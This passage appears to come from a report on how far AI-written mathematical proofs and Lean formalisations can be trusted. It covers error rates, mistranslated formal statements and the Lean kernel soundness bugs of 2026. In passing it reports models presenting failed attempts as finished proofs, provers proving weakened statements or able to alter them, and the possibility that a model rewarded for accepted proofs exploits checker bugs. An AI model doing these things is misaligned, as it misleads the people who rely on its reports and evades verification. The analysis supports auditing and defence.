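When the names were unfamiliar, the success rates of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which Li classes as reasoning models, showed no statistically significant drop. All five models took longer. Li concludes that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were partly matching familiar patterns, while the reasoning models could work from the structure of the axioms alone.

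The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. Li may have missed a real drop, and GPT-5's result was borderline. If the names made no difference to GPT-5's performance, variation as large as Li observed would still occur about 9% of the time. The disguised axioms are also still the Peano axioms, so a model might recognise arithmetic from their structure. Li found no model output that mentioned the resemblance, but a model could use it without mentioning it. Li acknowledges that axioms nobody has studied before would make a better test.

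Partly scrambled names sometimes hurt a model's reasoning more than random ones. Li suggests that a half-recognisable name distracts the model from the structure. If that is right, it matters for statutes and regulations, where words like "resident" or "income" have technical meanings close to their everyday ones.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them. The scores also reflect only whether Lean accepted each proof, so they don't measure how many of the rejected proofs would have convinced a person.

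### How often written proofs fail

People have to grade proofs written in ordinary language to find out whether they are correct. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The judges marked 43% of the proofs as correct.

Dekoninck and colleagues chose the problems so that the models would solve about half of them, so the remaining 57% is not a natural failure rate. When the models solved about 65% of the problems from national contests, the team added harder international ones. The corpus mainly shows how steeply reliability falls as problems get harder. In its main part, the best model on each contest solved 92% of the problems from the Irish Olympiad but only 18% of those on the IMO shortlist.

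Some of its other results depend less on the choice of problems. One set of problems asked for a definite answer, such as a number, so the judges could compare how often a model got the right answer with how often it also gave a correct proof. OpenAI's o3 got about as many answers right as Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the proof had to be correct too, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%. A right answer is therefore poor evidence that the derivation is valid, and it is weaker evidence for some models than for others.

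The models also seldom admitted failure, although their instructions described stating uncertainty as much better than making incorrect claims. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those. Most failed attempts therefore read like finished proofs. Asking the model to check its own work is of limited help. As a judge, o3 graded about 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of proofs by three other models.

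The human grades contain errors too. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The true error rate may be higher, because the judges' errors are probably not independent. When an invalid derivation looks plausible, a competent reader is more likely to miss an error that another has missed. The judges also accepted proofs that would lose only one or two points out of seven, so some of the "correct" proofs have small gaps.

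Judges of competition proofs could often consult a known solution, but open research problems have none. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model, checks its own proofs in ordinary language. It passed 212 of its responses as potentially correct.

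Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these. They found 137 (68.5%) to be fundamentally flawed, although every one had passed the agent's own check. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to pose, often a trivial one (discussed in the next section). For nine of the remaining 13, the literature already contained a solution, so only four seemed to be new.

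The count of new solutions fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts found earlier solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, reports five new solutions and eight old ones, presumably from an earlier version of the study. None of these changes came from a newly discovered mathematical error.

The relevant figure for the validity of Aletheia's derivations is 63 out of 200, and it applies only to responses that had already passed one screening. Dividing 13 by 700 would not give Aletheia's success rate at writing proofs, because nobody graded the 488 responses it screened out, and the 13 exclude valid proofs of unintended statements.

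Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, which relies at an important point on "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four thought the step was standard enough to state without proof, and the fifth marked the solution incorrect. They still disagreed after discussing it, so Feng and colleagues published a solution from another run. The dispute could not have arisen over a formal proof, which would have had to include a derivation of the step.

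Another test, First Proof, used ten problems from the research of leading mathematicians. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and published its attempts in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that for such problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". The trade publication eWeek ran the headline *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, while Scientific American called the round's results lukewarm. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models and would have been very surprised by ten. Ten problems are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the organisers planned a second round with tighter controls.

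### The OpenAI release of October 2026

Eight months later, far more proofs were awaiting review. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts mentioned in the first section, which an unreleased internal model had written. They report progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so most led to no published result. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

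Some of the papers settle famous questions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists one on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best solution to a problem. The guide also quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Sources differ on how many papers have formal proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure that 300 of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, had their main result formalised in Lean. The 719 is presumably the original 722 minus three that OpenAI withdrew. The Xena post gives about 45%, but it counts any paper with some Lean code, even if the code doesn't cover the main theorem. On either count, about 400 manuscripts had no machine check of their main result.

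OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, less than a day after the release. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction from that manuscript. One of the three is *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, a paper in algebraic geometry. By October 8, OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen manuscripts. A revision may correct anything from a misprint to a gap in a proof, so this number alone is weak evidence about validity.

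OpenAI's figure of three out of 722, about 0.4%, is not comparable with the 68.5% of Aletheia's candidates that failed. Mathematicians set out to grade every Aletheia candidate, while OpenAI's figure counts only the errors that came to light within a day. The internal model may well be far more reliable than Aletheia was ten months earlier, and the many formal proofs support that view, but a count of early withdrawals cannot establish it. As readers work through the manuscripts without formal proofs, the number of known errors can only rise.

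### How one error spreads

A mistake in another paper led to two of the three withdrawals. A derivation may use earlier theorems as premises, so any mistake in the derivations of those theorems carries over to it.

Even a low error rate per step adds up over a long proof. If a proof has fifty steps and each is correct with probability 99%, independently of the rest, the chance that all fifty are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Real errors are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a definition may go wrong wherever the definition appears. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever occur in the same proof, to 99%, if the steps are always either all correct or all wrong.

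The same arithmetic applies to a library of theorems. Suppose there are fifty theorems, each using the one before it, and each derivation is valid with probability 99%, again independently. On average, 49.5 of the derivations are valid, but only about 39 of the theorems have an unbroken chain of valid derivations back to the axioms. A reviewer who checks the last derivation and trusts the earlier theorems will probably find nothing wrong, although there is a 39% chance that at least one earlier derivation is invalid.

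A theorem whose proof fails may still be true, and a new proof would restore the results that depend on it. A theorem that contradicts the axioms or other known facts is a much worse problem. Suppose someone accepts the bad argument about Oakfield and records as a theorem that no charity under investigation may apply. This has the same effect as the extra rule in the first section, which made the base inconsistent once the records on Oakfield were added. Every later derivation could be valid and still reach an absurd conclusion.

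In the Conjecturing-Proving Loop of the previous section, Lean stops invalid derivations before they enter the library, so later theorems cannot depend on them. A collection of written proofs has no such check, so when an error appears, somebody has to work out which other results relied on the faulty one. OpenAI could do this within a day because the two dependent papers were in its own collection and only a day old. It would be harder after a few years, once other people had used the result in their own papers.

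## Whether the formal statement says what the theorem claims

A formal proof that Lean accepts cannot contain the faults in the previous section's table. But a person or a model wrote the formal statement, and if it differs from the ordinary-language claim, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same thing as the claim in ordinary language. Models now do much of the translation into Lean, which is called *autoformalisation*. In *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, Naskręcki divides the job into writing the formal statement and finding a proof that a machine can check. Lean can check the proof, but not whether the statement is faithful.

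### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. In slightly different notation, it is:

```
def FLT : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. If *x*, *y* and *z* are all 0 and *n* is 3, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the code, because `def` only names the statement and does not assert that it is true. The correct version also requires *x*, *y* and *z* to be nonzero.

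This mistake does limited harm, since nobody can prove a false statement in a consistent system. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose that someone notices the problem with 0 and adds a condition in the wrong place:

```
theorem FLT_repaired :
  (∀ m : ℕ, m > 0) → ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n :=
  fun h => absurd (h 0) (Nat.lt_irrefl 0)
```

This means that *if* every natural number is positive, then Fermat's equation has no solutions. The condition is false because 0 is not positive, and the one-line proof uses only that fact. Anyone who heard only that Lean had checked Fermat's Last Theorem would be badly misled.

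A formal statement that is stronger than the claim is generally harmless once it is proved, because the claim follows from it. But Lean also accepts, without warning, a proof of a statement that is weaker than the claim or unrelated to it.

The same thing happens to small lemmas inside a long proof. A post in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive describes an AI tool that mistranslated a lemma and then proved the mistranslated version. A person might have noticed that the proof was suspiciously easy. The writer thought the project's members would have found the mistake anyway when they tried to use the lemma, as long as the final theorems were stated correctly. Reviewers who only want to know whether the final theorem is true can therefore ignore the lemmas and check the theorem's statement.

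### The definitions behind a statement

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot a mistake in a two-line statement about whole numbers. Checking a statement takes more work when it uses more definitions, since any of them may be wrong and each may depend on others. The Hodge conjecture, which concerns the features of geometric shapes that come from polynomial equations, is an extreme case. In November 2026, a Lean version was under consideration for Google DeepMind's public collection of formal conjectures. According to Xena, it relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary definitions.

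The classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty for a theorem that has a formal proof. Groups are the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and the theorem lists all the finite ones that cannot be broken down into smaller ones. They form several infinite families, with 26 exceptions called *sporadic groups*. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof in October 2026. The statement is five lines long in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, but its file imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 other files. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. A reviewer reading 100 lines an hour would need 56 hours to get through them. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

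He considers Axiom's proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition had put some other group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the Monster would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and would have no proof.

However, this evidence would not reveal a faulty definition that let extra groups onto the list, because the theorem would then be weaker and still provable. If the list admitted every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. The length of Axiom's proof is evidence against an error that large, but not against one loose definition among many. Even this evidence is missing for the Hodge conjecture, because the code under consideration states it without a proof.

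Sometimes the formal statement is sound but states a different theorem from the paper's. Buzzard counts 290 results in OpenAI's October release that come with Lean code. For about 38 (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, without restrictions. The main theorem in its Lean file is instead Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formalisations were complete. He has no particular reason to expect faults in the other statements, but nobody has yet compared many of them with the papers.

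### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems asks, in effect, whether a smooth flow can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under its direction had found a flow that does, and that Lean had checked the result, as Quanta Magazine reported. The written proof, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a fluid that starts from rest and whose velocity grows without bound in finite time while its energy stays bounded.

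Four weeks later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argued that the Lean code does not correspond to this written proof, and that such code may give no confidence in a written argument.

Autoformalisation can have two aims. One is to get any Lean proof of a faithfully translated theorem. The other is to translate the written proof itself, so that checking the translation also checks the original. Current systems mostly do the first. For this, a system starts with the formal theorem and a written proof, drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Lean never compares the two proofs. If the written proof contains a real mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

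Bastounis and colleagues document two intermediate steps in the Navier–Stokes code that differ from the written version. In one, the Lean estimate requires control of one more derivative than the written estimate. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) discusses this example and notes that the extra requirement makes the Lean estimate strictly weaker.

The other departure comes in a proof that two solutions with velocities *u* and *v* must be the same. Let *w* be the difference between the velocities. The proof has to bound a quantity *L*, which involves *w* and the difference in pressure, over a region whose size depends on *R*. Let *B* measure how large *w* is in that region, let *A* measure how sharply it varies there, and let *C* stand for a constant, which may differ between the two versions. The bounds are:

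- Written proof: L ≤ (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]
- Lean: L ≤ C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

The last terms of the two bounds match once the factor 1/R is multiplied in, but the first terms do not, and the Lean bound depends on *A*. The written bound cannot be derived from the Lean bound. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

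The two versions differ because their proofs differ. The written proof cites a known theorem about a transformation of functions. The Lean proof instead uses a more elementary fact about the same transformation, presumably because that fact was easier to formalise.

Bastounis and colleagues also asked a GPT-6 model about this step, and it agreed that the bound and its derivation had changed. They had said in the prompt that they suspected a mistranslation, so the model's agreement adds little. The two formulas are better evidence, because anyone can compare them.

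### Whether ambiguity makes faithful translation impossible

The second part of the argument is theoretical. It has four premises:

1. A faithful translator must decline to translate a text that refers to something that does not exist.
2. Whether the thing exists can depend on a very hard computational question.
3. No algorithm can answer all such questions.
4. Lean does not solve the problem, because it can accept a translation of a text that the translator should have declined.

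It follows that no AI system can respond to every text with either a faithful translation or a correct refusal.

Their main example is a textbook author who picks a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients from a long list. The author defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number, no such *n* exists, and neither does *r*.

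Deciding whether *r* exists is harder than the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Bastounis and colleagues prove that with nine or more unknowns, even an algorithm that could look up whether any given program stops would fail for some polynomials.

Bastounis and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of nested limits that an algorithm needs. The halting problem needs one. An algorithm can run the program, answer "never stops" while the program is running, and change the answer if it stops. These answers eventually settle on the truth, though we may never know that they have. Deciding whether *r* exists needs two limits, and more elaborate definitions of the same kind need three, four and so on. They call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem"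 because a translator that handled all of these definitions would need more than any fixed number of limits.

The example for the fourth premise is the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − *n*. It has the solution x₁ = *n*, x₂ = 0 for every *n*, so *r* does not exist. But Mathlib's `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses `sInf` therefore sets *n* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

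All this is correct, but it has little bearing on a single statement that an expert can read, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every text. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, although the halting problem has no general solution. Bastounis and colleagues settle their own example in one line. The limit applies equally to people who follow a fixed procedure, so it gives no reason to prefer human translators.

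The result also assumes that the translator must reach a verdict every time. A translator that may answer "don't know" can avoid this kind of mistake. For instance, Mathlib's `Nat.find`, another function for the smallest natural number with a given property, requires a proof that such a number exists. A translator that used it would get stuck on x₁ + x₂ − n instead of inventing a value. It would also get stuck on some valid definitions, but that is a much smaller problem than a silent mistranslation. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a translator will have to leave many cases undecided.

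Ordinary mistakes seem a more pressing problem than undecidable ones. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reaction on a Lean forum. Jack McCarthy noted that Meta reported 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but he could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved exactly the results that were already in Mathlib. Both were plainly annoyed and commented on only parts of the project, so their comments do not give an error rate for the whole. But Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems, and the check missed faults that experts found quickly.

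### Whether a mismatch with the written proof matters

In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) consider the case where the formal statement is faithful and only the written and formal proofs differ. A model writes a proof in ordinary language and then a Lean version. A person confirms that the premises and conclusion of the two match, and Lean checks the steps. Le Duc and Liberti prove that if both checks are correct, the Lean version is a valid proof of the theorem, but they stress that the written version may still be invalid.

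So the mismatches are no reason to doubt that the Navier–Stokes theorem is true. The weaker estimates in the Lean code were strong enough for the proof, or Lean would have rejected the steps that use them. Bastounis and colleagues also do not show that either written estimate is false.

The mismatches matter to anyone who relies on the written argument. A mathematician who cites the written pressure bound in another paper has no machine check of it, whatever the announcement said about Lean. Few people will read the code, so most will also learn the method from the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues reasonably worry that the Lean check could lead people to accept a wrong explanation of a true theorem.

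Still, "no confidence" is too strong for a Lean proof that keeps most of the written structure. Where a formal lemma matches a written one, the check confirms the written lemma. Where they differ, reviewers can use the Lean version to repair the written lemma if it is wrong. Reviewers need a list of which written lemmas have a matching formal statement, but making one is slow. Bastounis and colleagues call the manual comparison of just two examples "highly time consuming". They also predict, from a preliminary look, that OpenAI's proof about the related Euler equations has substantial mistranslations, but they have not examined it as carefully.

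OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. *From Dependency to Compositionality* accepts the theorem about ambiguity and the Navier–Stokes example. It treats an ambiguous sentence as having a set of possible translations and requires a system to have an explicit policy for handling them. This seems sensible because it allows the system to show the alternatives to a person who knows what the author meant.

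### A faithful translation of the wrong question

Even if the Lean statement matches the official Navier–Stokes problem, that problem may not capture what mathematicians wanted to know. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. The loophole is presumably the use of an outside force, which the official wording allows. A solution that starts from rest needs such a force, because a fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it. Many mathematicians were more interested in a fluid with no outside force.

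The same thing happened on a larger scale with Aletheia. Most of its technically correct solutions answered questions that Erdős had not meant to ask. He often stated his problems briefly, and leaving out a condition that any specialist would take for granted can make a hard problem trivial. A model that searches for any valid answer to the problem as written is likely to find such gaps. Translating these problems into Lean would not have helped, because a faithful translation would have had the same gaps. Only someone who knows why a question is interesting can tell that the answer doesn't address what Erdős meant to ask.

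### How to audit a statement

The easiest protection is to write as few new definitions as possible. Thousands of theorems depend on Mathlib's reviewed definitions, so someone would probably have noticed a serious fault in them. Mathlib also has its own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, with the conditions that Buzzard's version lacks. But good definitions don't guarantee a good statement, since Buzzard's false version uses only standard numbers and operations. A reviewer also has to know Lean's conventions, such as the value of `sInf` on an empty set or the rule that 1/0 is 0.

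The statement and any new definitions should then go into a short file without the proof, so that the reviewer can see everything that affects the meaning. For the classification of finite simple groups, the relevant definitions make up only about 2% of the code that the statement's file imports. Someone must also confirm that the proof establishes exactly the statement in the short file (the next section describes a tool for this). The file must be public too. In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, Freeman (2026) asked on a Lean forum about a supposed Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations are well behaved, and another user replied that the promised file had not appeared.

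It is best to settle the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof. In *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026), a model compares each formal statement with its source passage and has the statement redrafted until it seems faithful. The system then locks the statements so that the prover cannot make its task easier by changing them. The lock is a good idea, but given Meta's experience, an AI reviewer's approval should not be the last check.

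A reviewer can test a definition by proving simple facts about it. A definition of "prime" should make 2 prime and 4 not prime. The faulty definition in the first section, under which there were no primes, would have failed the first of these checks. For the sporadic groups, a reviewer could prove that each has its known size, such as 7,920 elements for the smallest, the Mathieu group M₁₁. A reviewer can test a theorem by finding an example that meets all its conditions. `FLT_repaired` would fail this test because it assumes that every natural number is positive, which nobody can show. Trying small values also helps. A program that started from 0 would refute Buzzard's version on its first attempt. A wrong definition can pass many easy tests, so the most useful tests involve borderline cases such as 0, 1 and the empty set.

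Another method is to have two people write the definitions independently and then prove in Lean that they agree. They should compare the definitions, not the finished theorems, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. Given a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, one can easily prove in Lean that the theorem holds if and only if 1 + 1 = 2. Proving that two definitions of "prime" are equivalent requires showing that they agree on every number. The method fails when both people share a misunderstanding. If neither remembers that Lean's natural numbers include 0, they may well write the same false statement, and two models with similar training data are probably even more likely to do so.

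A reviewer still has to compare the premises and conclusion with the original claim by hand. Because the proof has passed the check, the reviewer can look mainly for errors that weaken the theorem, such as an extra premise or a conclusion that covers less than it should. Whether a definition weakens the theorem by being too broad or too narrow depends on where it appears. In the classification theorem, too narrow a definition of "finite simple group" would weaken the theorem, and so would too broad a definition of a sporadic group.

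Comparing statements by hand can hold up a project. Le Duc and Liberti reported that their procedure had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and almost a third of 66 conjectures in number theory. They warned readers not to treat any of the proofs as correct yet, because formalisation, which people did partly by hand, was taking much longer than expected. Their guarantee assumes the person who compares the statements makes no mistakes. They suspect such a mistake would be extremely hard to catch, because people tend to stop doubting a proof once they hear a proof assistant has checked it.

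## How far the proof checker can be trusted

People who trust a proof because Lean accepted it are relying on more than a faithful statement. The proof might use an axiom that nobody meant to allow. Lean's logic might be inconsistent, or its kernel might have a bug. Even a correctly written kernel could give a wrong answer if the compiler that built it or the computer that ran it had a fault.

For years these risks were mostly theoretical. In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found several faults in Lean's kernel and another in the software around it. One false proof passed two separate checkers. Lean's developers fixed the faults quickly and then changed how Lean proofs can be rechecked.

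### The axioms and the logic

The axioms are the easiest part to check, because Lean can list them. For most theorems in mathematics, the list has at most three names. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets one treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same number. `Classical.choice` picks a member from any collection that has one. Any other name needs an explanation. An unfinished proof adds an axiom called `sorryAx`, and a proof that runs compiled code to do a long calculation adds an axiom that the compiler is right.

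It is harder to establish that the logic is consistent. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set theory of the time by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Lean's logic is a form of *type theory*, which Russell introduced two years later. Hales explains that in type theory the description of such a set is a grammatical error. That removes one contradiction, but there could be others. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so logicians instead prove that one system is consistent if another is.

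For Lean, the other system is ordinary set theory with some *inaccessible cardinals* added, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations on sets. Mario Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if this extended set theory is, a result that *Lean4Lean* summarises. Bresolin and Mamino prove a closer connection in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. A claim about only natural numbers and sets of natural numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Set theorists have worked with such cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction.

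A consistent system can still prove false statements, but for many famous theorems consistency is enough to rule this out. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, four whole numbers would form a counterexample, and Lean could in principle prove this by calculation. Lean's logic would then prove both the theorem and its negation. So if the logic is consistent and the proof is valid, the theorem is true. The same reasoning covers the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers discussed below, because it is equivalent to a claim that a calculation with one whole number could refute. This reasoning does not cover theorems about arbitrary infinite sets.

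All of this concerns the logic as described on paper. The kernel, the program meant to implement that logic, may do so incorrectly.

### Why a second checker helps

A *soundness bug* is a mistake that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. A smaller kernel has less code that could contain one. According to *Lean4Lean*, no one ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel, partly for speed, with arithmetic on very large numbers and direct support for more complicated data types, and these features introduced some soundness bugs.

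Lean stores each finished proof as an object, so anyone can export it to a file and check it with a different program. The main alternative checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, writing a checker is "not an afternoon project", but a determined amateur could do it. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that an online collection called the Lean Kernel Arena now has 36 checkers.

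Two checkers protect well against accidents, because an invalid step that a model writes by mistake gets through only if both checkers wrongly accept it. They protect less well against someone looking for faults, because a single false proof can exploit one fault in the first checker and an unrelated fault in the second. If each checker independently has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable fault, the chance that two checkers both have one is 1%, and the chance that six all have one is one in a million.

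Real checkers are not independent, because programmers sometimes copy one another's methods, and any who work from the same description of the logic will repeat its mistakes. One in a million is therefore much too optimistic, though each extra checker still helps.

How much checking a proof needs also depends on where it came from. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes between proofs that users wrote themselves, proofs from people they trust, and proofs from someone trying to trick them. A language model doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups. It may not be trying to trick anyone, but if its training rewards accepted proofs, exploiting a bug could earn the same reward as finding a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, has not yet seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to.

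### The faults of July and August 2026

On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes (2026) play down the bug's importance because a hostile program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

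A more serious bug came to light three days later. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda both accepted the disproof, although it was invalid.

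On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later (De Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's release notes (2026) for the new version, 4.32.2, dated the same day, include a warning that the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem, even under the recommended procedure.

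The kernel was missing a check on one part of a complicated kind of data type. De Moura, Lean's creator, stresses that this was a programming mistake and that the logic was sound. Ordinary Lean files could not trigger the bug, because another part of Lean runs that check first.

Nanoda did make this check but left out a different one, so the two programs accepted the same false proof for unrelated reasons. Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault in nanoda, and a fix had come out about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's disproof passed only because the copy of nanoda was a week old. He believes the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for these data types was a port of the official code.

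Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers examine the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which found more programming mistakes. The developers fixed all of them. A patch on August 21 fixed bugs in both the kernel and the *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and the developers urged everyone on an earlier version to upgrade (Lean release notes, 2026). The next main version, 4.34.0, came out on September 14. It fixed three soundness bugs found through adversarial testing with AI and added defensive checks (Lean release notes for version 4.34.0, 2026).

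Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one of that summer's faults that a correct kernel would not have prevented. It was in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text. The security company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, and exploited it to make Lean display check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version with the August fixes.

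### Does the kernel do too much?

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, drew two lessons from the Collatz affair. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he first objects to the size of Lean's kernel. Isabelle also has complicated data types and recursive functions, but its developers construct them from a few basic principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks and understands why people avoid it. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

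Paulson also objects to storing proofs. About half a century ago, Robin Milner designed a proof assistant, LCF, around a protected data type for theorems. Only the rules of inference can create an object of this type, so every such object must have a derivation, and the program can discard the derivation. Lean keeps it, even though its logic treats all proofs of a statement as equal, as Paulson (2026) had pointed out a few months earlier in *Why not just use Lean?*. Defenders of this practice say that a second program can check a stored proof, but Paulson knew of no case in which one had found a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that doesn't start when the first car breaks down.

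De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, does not mention the post but answers part of its argument. Nanoda caught all the further mistakes that Selsam's search had found in the kernel. This shows that a second checker can catch what the first one misses, though not that nanoda has ever stopped a false proof in ordinary use, because these mistakes came from a deliberate search.

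De Moura also defends stored proofs on security grounds. Some users had suggested restricting the custom programs that can send definitions to the kernel. He replies that an attacker could instead alter files or memory directly, so the kernel must be able to reject bad definitions on its own, in its own process. Stored proofs make this possible because a checker can read them as plain data, without running the code that produced them. Under Milner's design, rechecking a theorem normally requires running that code again.

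Paulson seems right about the size of the kernel, and Lean's developers are now trying to simplify it. De Moura has the stronger argument on stored proofs, at least for proofs that an AI system wrote and no person has read. But such proofs take a lot of space to store and a lot of computation to check, as soon became clear with the Riemann hypothesis.

For anyone concerned mainly with soundness, Paulson recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4, or "the ultimate", Candle, a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct. Lean had nothing comparable in July.

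### Checkers that come with a proof

Joachim Breitner started work on a proof checker two days after the Collatz report. His first idea was to have it justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. It is more efficient to prove once that a checker never accepts a bad proof, and then run it without the bookkeeping.

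Under Breitner's close supervision, Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche, a Lean kernel, and proved it consistent. De Moura (2026) announced it on October 15 in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Lean files build up *environments*, which are collections of definitions and theorems. The theorem about con-leche states that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, Lean's types are interpreted as sets and the objects of each type as members of its set, so that everything in the environment holds. A contradiction holds in no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one.

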